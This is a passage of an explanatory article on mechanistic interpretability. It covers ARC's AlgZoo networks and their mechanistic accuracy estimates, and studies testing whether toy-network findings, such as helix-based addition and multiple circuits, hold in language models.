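Sun and Toneva tested the method on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand and turned them into transformers. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They then used the training technique of Gupta and colleagues to make 100 networks for each algorithm.

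Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for networks with different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 for a sorting and a counting algorithm. The method can therefore detect degrees of similarity, which may suit disputed cases like the Clock and the Pizza, but it does not establish how different two algorithms must be to count as distinct.

Sun and Toneva also applied their method to the name-completion task in two families of language models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. However, Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to decide which parts of the models they could safely alter. If a circuit leaves out a part that matters, the altered copies may no longer use the original algorithm, in which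 case they can't serve as a reference for the comparison.

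## How large a network has been explained completely?

Nanda and colleagues explained a modular-addition network with about 227,000 weights. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to check whether AI systems are safe, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but failed. ARC's figure is so much lower mainly because ARC has a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation.

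### Deducing the accuracy from the weights

AlgZoo contains recurrent networks and transformers trained on four kinds of task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. The numbers come from a normal distribution, so nobody can try all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

For ARC, explaining such a network means working out from its weights how accurate it should be. This mechanistic estimate has to follow from the network's structure rather than from its behaviour on test inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows the difference with an example like this one. A network takes 20 bits as input, and a rough first analysis suggests that its average output is 0. We then run 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. An estimate based on sampling would now be near 1. A mechanistic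 estimate can count only the inputs that have been checked, so it is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until something in the weights gives a reason to expect a 1 on other inputs.

Mechanistic estimates can be poor. If a network has to choose between ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, made without looking at its weights. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

One score compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, testing it on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1−p)/N. The 432-weight network is 95.3% accurate, so a test on 1,000 inputs is typically off by 0.7 percentage points and takes about 3 million multiplications. A mechanistic estimate has to be at least as accurate without using more computation. ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists, given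 suitable hints about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

The other score, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A fact that had a one in two chance of being true adds one bit, and a fact that had a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, the total surprise is 1,000 bits, the same as for 1,000 coin flips that all land heads. If 30 facts about the weights, each with a one in two chance of being true, imply that every answer must be right, the total falls to 30 bits.

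ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the amount of selection that went into the weights. If only one in 2⁴⁰ random networks would do the task as well as the trained one, training supplied 40 bits of selection. An explanation with a total surprise of 500 bits must be treating many facts with a common cause as separate coincidences.

### The network with ten weights

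The smallest network ARC analyses reads two numbers, x and then y, and has to say which is second-largest, which here just means smaller. It has two hidden units, u and v, which it updates after each number. ARC built a perfect version by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1:

- After x: u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x).
- After y: u′ = ReLU(y − u + v) and v′ = ReLU(−y + u − v).
- The network picks x if u′ is larger and y if v′ is larger.

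Since u − v always equals x, the last activations are ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). On the input (3, 5) they are 2 and 0, so the network correctly picks the 3.

In the trained network, the weights between the hidden units have the same signs but different sizes. Made-up weights that follow the trained pattern would give u′ = ReLU(y − 0.5u + 1.2v) and v′ = ReLU(−y + 1.5u − 0.8v). Which ReLUs are active depends on the input. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network only computes weighted sums, and the set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. This network has six:

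| Region | u′ | v′ | v′ − u′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y below 0.5x | 0 | 1.5x − y | 1.5x − y |
| x > 0, y between 0.5x and 1.5x | y − 0.5x | 1.5x − y | 2x − 2y |
| x > 0, y above 1.5x | y − 0.5x | 0 | 0.5x − y |
| x < 0, y above 0.8x | y − 1.2x | 0 | 1.2x − y |
| x < 0, y between 1.2x and 0.8x | y − 1.2x | 0.8x − y | 2x − 2y |
| x < 0, y below 1.2x | 0 | 0.8x − y | 0.8x − y |

The network is right if v′ − u′ is positive whenever y is smaller than x and negative whenever y is larger. Four of the regions lie entirely on one side of the line y = x, and there the sign is right by a clear margin. The line runs through the other two, so the coefficients of x and y must be equal in size there. They are, because 0.5 + 1.5 and 1.2 + 0.8 both equal 2. If the 1.5 were 1.499, v′ − u′ would be 1.999x − 2y for positive x, and the network would wrongly pick x on the input (1, 0.9998).

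Training balanced the real network's coefficients only to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore switches answers along a line slightly tilted from y = x, and it is wrong on inputs between the two lines. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of a full circle between the lines. The gap is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions, and a full circle is 2π radians. The predicted error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to what ARC measured.

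ARC points out that sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to match this, whereas the deduction took a handful of operations. But a small squared error is less impressive here than it sounds, because a guess of 100% would be off by only 1 in 13,000, and sampling would need about 13,000 inputs to do equally well. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point about a combination lock, where guessing that a random combination never opens it is almost exactly right and takes no work. ARC's remedy is to add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and to average a method's error over many noisy copies, so that a fixed guess does badly.

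The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to 1 part in 2,048 in the two middle regions | 22 |

Rescaling the units to a standard size beforehand costs nothing, because it works for any weights. (The four comparisons seem to follow from the size checks, because in each outer region the ratio of the coefficients is the size of one of those four weights. The total would then be 36.)

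Whether 40 bits is few enough depends on how much selection took place during training, which ARC did not measure. The weights limit that selection to at most 320 bits, if each weight takes up 32 bits. ARC thinks training probably had to balance the coefficients to get the error so low, in which case those 22 bits come from selection rather than coincidence. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming full understanding.

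### Why checking every region fails in larger networks

ARC describes this analysis as brute force because it goes through the linear regions one at a time. The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers, one per step. Each unit's ReLU is either on or off at each step, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁸. Most cannot occur (for instance, only two patterns are possible after the first number), but the number that can occur still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

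Brute force then fails on both time and surprise. Visiting the regions takes far longer than running a few thousand samples. If each region adds even one bit of surprise, the total soon exceeds the 13,824 bits that the weights take up, which is more than training could have selected. Even if every check on the list is correct, the network's success would still look like an enormous number of separate accidents.

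The 32-weight network, which takes three numbers as input, is already deep enough that ARC did not consider pure brute force adequate. ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation cover several regions. They produced two estimates, one using more of these symmetries than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that they fully understood the network by the surprise measure.

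| Numbers read | Hidden units | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden units |

### What ARC knows about the network with 432 weights

For the largest of the three, ARC looked for units with recognisable jobs. After rescaling, some units turned out to have weights close to 1, −1 or 0, and to depend on only a few others. If we round those weights, five units follow simple rules. Here x is the number the network has just read, and the other terms are activations from the step before:

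- Unit 2 becomes unit 2 + unit 4.
- Unit 4 becomes ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4).
- Unit 6 becomes ReLU(unit 2 − x).
- Unit 7 becomes ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x).
- Unit 1 becomes ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x).

On a list that begins 2, 5, 3, 4, they produce:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
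| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Units 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). Unit 7 is that maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 does the same calculation but ignores the number just before the latest, and unit 1 instead ignores the one before that. In the last row, unit 7 is 1 because the maximum, 5, is one more than the latest number, 4. Unit 1 ignores the 5, so it is 0. Comparing the two units shows that 5 is the largest number and 4 is the second largest.

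ARC's researchers extended this idea by hand-building a network with 22 hidden units, which computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn and is right 99% of the time. This shows that the algorithm works, but it doesn't show that the trained network uses it. ARC names three gaps. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections and follow no simple rule. The researchers could not find counterparts in the hand-built network for most of the trained units. They also rounded the weights without working out how much error this introduces, and the error grows as the units become more complex. Because of these gaps, they cannot deduce why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%.

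### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC publicly challenged others to find a mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy that is as good as one from sampling. One reader soon found that the input that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden units at each step depends almost entirely on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest arrived. A formula with these three quantities explained 99.2% of the variation in that input, though only about 95% for some subsets. The reader had not studied the other units in depth and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

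Another reader, Martin Keane, set every input except the two largest to zero, and the accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's errors must come from interference by the smaller numbers. He also found that nearly every ablation hurt accuracy badly, so the units without a simple rule are needed too. Later he noticed that the pattern of active ReLUs is quite stable after a large number has arrived. Once the pattern is known, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix, which is much easier to study. A reply under ARC's post had asked for an accuracy estimate based on correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in test runs. Keane was not sure his analysis met that request.

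As of 12 November 2026, ARC had not announced a solution on its website. ARC itself has turned to networks with random weights as a first step towards trained ones. Its May 2026 paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports a method for estimating the average output of such networks. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and higher-order correlations of the activations layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

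This does not yet help with AlgZoo. The method keeps only the simplest correlations, which is safe when the weights are random, but training can make particular complicated correlations important. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones, even with random weights, because recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step.

Depth is a problem too. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have run a contest to improve estimates for random networks, and the opening phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. *Predicting a network without running*, by jamesrahenry, reports that one team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value and found that it would still have come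 only about fifth. For the next phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers switched to wider networks with half as many layers, which should suit mechanistic methods better.

### Does understanding require an accuracy estimate?

Anyone who knows that a network follows a correct algorithm exactly also knows that its accuracy is 100%. But most trained networks follow an algorithm only approximately, so someone can know the algorithm without being able to estimate the accuracy. The ten-weight network compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other. Someone who knows this, and knows how the two units do it, has arguably understood the algorithm already, just as a mechanic can understand an engine without being able to deduce its fuel consumption from the drawings. The figure of 1 in 13,000 adds information about how precisely training tuned the weights.

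Still, the larger network shows why ARC wants a numerical estimate that can be checked. "It tracks maxima with one number left out" sounds like an algorithm, and the evidence for it is good for the five units. Without an estimate to check, a researcher could easily stop there and overlook the network's dependence on 11 other units. ARC argues that interpretability researchers have worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partially understanding very complex ones.

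Passing ARC's test does not guarantee understanding in the ordinary sense either. An explanation could pass just by containing the correct accuracy figure. To prevent this, ARC requires that the same explanation be usable to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, such as how accurate it is when the first number is 1.3. Even then, the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because ARC intends it for an algorithm to use. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

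One improvement in accuracy during the contest came without insight. According to jamesrahenry, two teams found that multiplying the formula method's answer by roughly 0.992 made its score about three times better, but nobody could derive the constant. ARC writes in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on fine-tuned constants, and a separate prize rewards the method that most improves understanding.

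The word "mechanistic" is supposed to exclude such tricks, but a researcher writing on ARC's website in 2026 concedes that they have no clear definition of it. He stresses that he does not speak for the whole organisation. He also writes that they do not fully understand how to identify the structure in a network and use it to correct an estimate in even one non-trivial case, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

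A looser standard counts a network as explained if researchers can state its algorithm, say what the main groups of units contribute, and predict the effects of intervening on them. The modular-addition network comes close to meeting this standard, since formulas can replace most of its ReLU units. A mechanistic estimate would be less useful for that network, because a computer can try every input and people want to know how the network adds. The compact proofs for the permutation networks are stricter than ARC's test in one respect, since ARC's test uses an estimate, which can turn out too high.

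The looser standard is harder to apply consistently, because researchers have to judge which omissions matter. Nanda and colleagues left part of the multiplication step unexplained. That might have seemed a minor detail, but it later became the subject of the dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms. For each of their parity networks, He and colleagues can say exactly which hidden units carry the running answer, but not how the weights update it. Whether those networks count as explained depends on whether an explanation has to include the update.

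Casper's challenges ran into the same difficulty. He had asked for both the secret rule and the mechanism. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn say they understand how the transformer labels its inputs, but they don't claim to have found the original rule, which they argue it never learned. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk, according to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*.

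## Do findings from toy tasks hold in language models?

Casper set his challenges on small networks, but he doubted that such networks were a good guide to larger ones. In the same 2023 series of posts, he criticised interpretability researchers for choosing problems with clean solutions. Whether he was right depends partly on how many findings from toy networks also hold in language models.

### The argument over toy tasks

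The steps of the Clock algorithm fit into three lines, and Nanda and colleagues could recognise them because they already knew the trigonometric identities. Much of what a language model does, such as judging whether a joke suits its reader, may have no short description. A method that works by matching a network to a known formula could succeed on every toy task and still find nothing in a language model, or explain it falsely. Researchers also select which toy networks to explain, so their successes are weak evidence about the rest. Zhong and colleagues, for example, identified algorithms only for networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, about a third of their one-layer transformers.

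Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) extend the criticism to the whole field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers. They argue that years of work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They also mention a March 2025 announcement by Google DeepMind researchers that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. This was a setback for mechanistic interpretability, but it is weak evidence against toy tasks, because researchers developed sparse autoencoders for large models, and the networks with known circuits that Gupta and colleagues built had too few features to test sparse autoencoders.

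Defenders of toy tasks reply that if a method can't find a known mechanism, such as the carry in a network trained to carry, there is little reason to believe what it reports about a model like Llama, whose mechanisms are unknown. The control experiment of Bayat Makou and colleagues, with its two rules for answering, is a test of this kind. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared only 21%. Connections found for just one rule did not help with the other. The procedure passed, but Bayat Makou and colleagues add that this does not show that it would detect mechanisms that compete naturally inside a pretrained model.

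This defence is stronger for methods than for findings. An explanation of how one network adds modulo 113 is of limited interest unless other networks do something similar. But one small network is enough to show that a test can give misleading results.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 for a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers judge methods by how useful they are on real models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this approach and the "ambitious" pursuit of complete mechanistic understanding as separate research orientations. The pragmatic standard avoids the problem of clean solutions, because researchers don't choose real models for their tidiness. However, a method can be useful and still be wrong about the mechanism. For example, the diagonal direction in the small network described earlier reliably switched the output, although the network never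 used it.

### Do language models add on circles?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This is ordinary addition, without a modulus, so the sums never wrap around. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

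Kantamneni and Tegmark took a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360, much as Nanda and colleagues had done with their network's embeddings. Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out. The researchers added a wave with a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and a straight line, because the activations grew steadily along one direction as the number increased. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, the shape of a spring. Their helix has one line and four circles, one for each wave, so it describes each number with nine coordinates.

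For 37 + 45, an adder of this kind would add the positions on each circle separately:

| Part of the helix | 37 | 45 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | 0 | It is even |
| Period 5 | 2/5 turn | 0 | 2/5 turn | It is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 7/10 turn | 5/10 turn | 2/10 turn | It ends in 2 |
| Period 100 | 37/100 turn | 45/100 turn | 82/100 turn | Its last two digits are 82 |
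| Line | 37 | 45 | 82 | It is about 82 |

On the circle with period 100, 82 and 72 are far enough apart to distinguish, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 82 into 83. Neighbours are 36° apart on the circle with period 10. 82 and 182 fall on the same point of both circles, so the line is needed to separate them. The circles make up for one another's weaknesses, as the five frequencies do in the modular-addition network. However, the toy network's frequencies changed between training runs, while the periods here follow decimal notation.

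To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with a different first number and overwrote the activations at that number. If they insert what the helix predicts for 37 into 12 + 45, for example, the score of 82 should rise. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of sums and took the best layer:

| What they inserted | Rise in the score of the right answer |
|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 |
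| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| A general-purpose summary of the activations | 6.13 |
| A curve built from powers of the number | 3.09 |

Principal component analysis (PCA), the general-purpose summary, keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. Here it had as many coordinates as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so a helix cannot fit just any arrangement of the numbers. The helix did worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0, so GPT-J probably stores something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

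Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Only about 1% of the MLP units matter much. With the rest replaced by their averages, the model still completed 80% of the test sums correctly. Replacing the inputs of these important units with formulas that use the four periods kept roughly three quarters of the performance.

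How GPT-J computes the angle for a+b remains unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the identity cos(a+b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step. Nanda and colleagues also left it unexplained in the toy network, and it is the step on which the Clock and the Pizza differ. Both algorithms produce the angle for a+b, at least approximately, so finding that angle inside GPT-J does not show which of them produced it. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the algorithm the Clock because they regard the sum's helix as its core, but their experiments support the broader claim that these models place numbers on circles and compute where the sum belongs.

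The match is also weaker in some models than in others. In Llama, the sum's helix accounted for less of the effect, which Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute to Llama's more complicated MLPs. Gemma 2 reads each digit as a separate token, so it must also have a way to combine digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may use the Clock and other methods at once.

An adder of this kind doesn't need a carry. In the example, 7/10 and 5/10 of a turn add up to more than a full turn, so the position passes zero and ends at 2/10. This could be one reason Mueller and colleagues had so much trouble finding a carry in Llama 3.1.

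Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention a rival claim by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular units instead of a definite algorithm. The two accounts may overlap, because a unit that responds whenever the sum ends in 2 can be described as either a heuristic or a wave with period 10.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. The other works like a table of last digits, where 6 and 9 give 5. Together they determine the answer, 95. This split resembles the helix, where the line and the largest circle give the size and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. But looking up a pair of digits is different from adding angles. The account is closer to the approximate Chinese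 remainder theorem of McCracken and colleagues, since each path only narrows the answer down.

So the toy result predicted how these models represent numbers better than it predicted the steps they take. That still helps researchers decide where to look among billions of weights.

### Do language models have many circuits for one behaviour?

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a tiny XOR network, and left open whether larger networks have the same problem. Three studies from 2026 have reported different results for language models. One found that different circuits do the same thing, another found that they don't, and the third found that alternative circuits are common mainly when the model's confidence in its answer is low.

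Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each input contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target next. The researchers sorted the words into four groups by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed group as a control. They ran ACDC three times for each group in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

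In the largest model, two circuits from different groups shared 37% of their connections on average, and two from the same group shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search. When the researchers tested circuits on words from other groups, average accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points. They also added the connections that ACDC had found for only one group to those it had found for every group. This helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as it helped the group the connections came from.

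The most direct evidence comes from a test that does not depend on the circuits. The researchers overwrote each model's activations at the last position of the input with activations from an input that had rarer or more common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both inputs came from the same group.

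The circuits aren't always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. The asymmetry mostly reversed in a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, although the circuits there also worked well across groups. The researchers can't say whether a model contains several independent pathways or ACDC keeps different pieces of one redundant mechanism.

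### Circuits that fail on different examples

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analyst's choices rather than the inputs' word frequencies. He searched GPT-2 small for name-completion circuits under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The settings included how to ablate a connection, how to measure a circuit's quality and how strict to be about its size. Fewer than half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had 4% of their connections in common.

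Mahale wanted to know whether such circuits could serve as evidence under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. He wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many parts are involved. When he compared two combinations of settings, the statements differed 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, attributes the behaviour to many parts concentrated in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to a few parts in late layers.

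Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When circuits are the same size, statements about which layers matter most differ 27% of the time. The figure is 38% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the search results are more consistent than chance, but two analysts could still easily disagree.

Mahale also tested whether his circuits were interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples. He corrected for chance agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two circuits agree only as often as they would if their mistakes were unrelated, and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.015, and he concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

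The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compared different kinds of circuit. Every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and these were right about half the time, which is chance level for a choice between two names. Circuits that perform at chance will fail on different examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time.

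The two studies also use "interchangeable" in different senses. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly compared average accuracy. They also reported that pairs of circuits in the larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but this figure needs the same correction for chance agreement. If two circuits are each right on 96% of examples and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 92.2% and both are wrong on 0.2%, so they agree on about 92%. At 88% accuracy, they agree on 79%. The circuits in the four larger models averaged between 88% and 96%, so unrelated mistakes would produce almost exactly the agreement the researchers measured. The circuits may well be equally accurate but fail on different examples, in which case the two studies' results are consistent.

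Someone could check this by applying both tests to circuits of similar accuracy in one model. Mahale has planned but not yet run a repetition on Pythia-160m, one of the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. Both studies are evidence against treating a single discovered circuit as the mechanism. One response is to report only the parts that a search finds consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this with a statistical guarantee in *Certified Circuits*.

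### Alternatives when the model is unsure

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined groups of individual units, starting from an example in Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In that example, removing a group of 18 units from the large model Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many of the units in such a group are needed, and whether other units would work as well.

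Yavuz used three smaller models and questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. For each question, he chose 12 units and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one. Overwriting 12 random units never had this effect.

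Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset, as researchers do with toy networks. Changing the answer rarely required all twelve units. For the *Lion King* question, four were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no units could each change the answer.

Such alternatives seemed to be more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the difference between the scores of the right answer and the intermediate one. Alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a difference below 4, and in 4 of the 13 cases with a larger difference. He calls this finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

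Counting alone explains some of the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 units lowers the difference by 1. If the difference is 2.5, any three units change the answer, and the 12 units can be divided into four separate sets of three. If the difference is 6.5, it takes seven units, and any two sets of seven chosen from 12 must overlap. In the confident cases, then, this group of 12 is too small to contain two separate sets that are each strong enough to change the answer, so these cases don't show that the model has only one mechanism.

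Yavuz's question also differs from those of the other two studies:

| Study | What varied | What counts as an alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Frequency of the words | A different circuit that does the task about as well | Common |
| Mahale | Settings of the search | A different circuit that succeeds on the same examples | Hardly any sign of it |
| Yavuz | Subset of 12 chosen units | A separate set of units that can change the answer | In 17 of 28 cases |

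A set of units that can push the model towards a wrong answer may not be the set that normally produces the right one. Yavuz's results are therefore about how many ways there are to interfere with a behaviour, while the other two studies are about how many circuits can carry it out. Méloux and colleagues could list every explanation for XOR, but none of these three studies does so. Still, all three support the same conclusion as the toy networks, that finding one explanation does not rule out others.

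Setting units to zero can also mislead researchers about what the units do, in language models as well as in toy tasks. In a separate experiment, Yavuz chose 12 units in a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect. But when he replaced the chosen units' activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The units had nearly the same activations whatever the question was, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular city, even though most researchers would take the 27% drop as evidence that they matter for the question. Gupta and colleagues had the same problem when they zeroed parts of their small networks.

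### Making a language model more like a toy network

Researchers can also train language models that are easier to explain, instead of testing whether toy findings carry over to ordinary ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread one step of a computation over many units.

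The models were tested on simple tasks in Python code. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task is small enough to describe in words. Early units detect the quotation mark and its kind, and a later attention head copies the kind to the end of the text. Circuits for such tasks were much smaller in these models than in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

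A model of a given size predicts text less well when it has fewer non-zero weights. Making the model larger while keeping it sparse partly makes up for this, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and even GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights.

A version of the critics' objection also applies here. Matching quotation marks has a short, clean solution, so finding a readable circuit for it is little evidence about tasks that lack such a solution. The sparse models do improve on toy networks in one respect, because they learned from real code and weren't trained specifically to match quotation marks. But they are separate from ordinary models, and an ordinary model may match quotation marks just as reliably in a different way.
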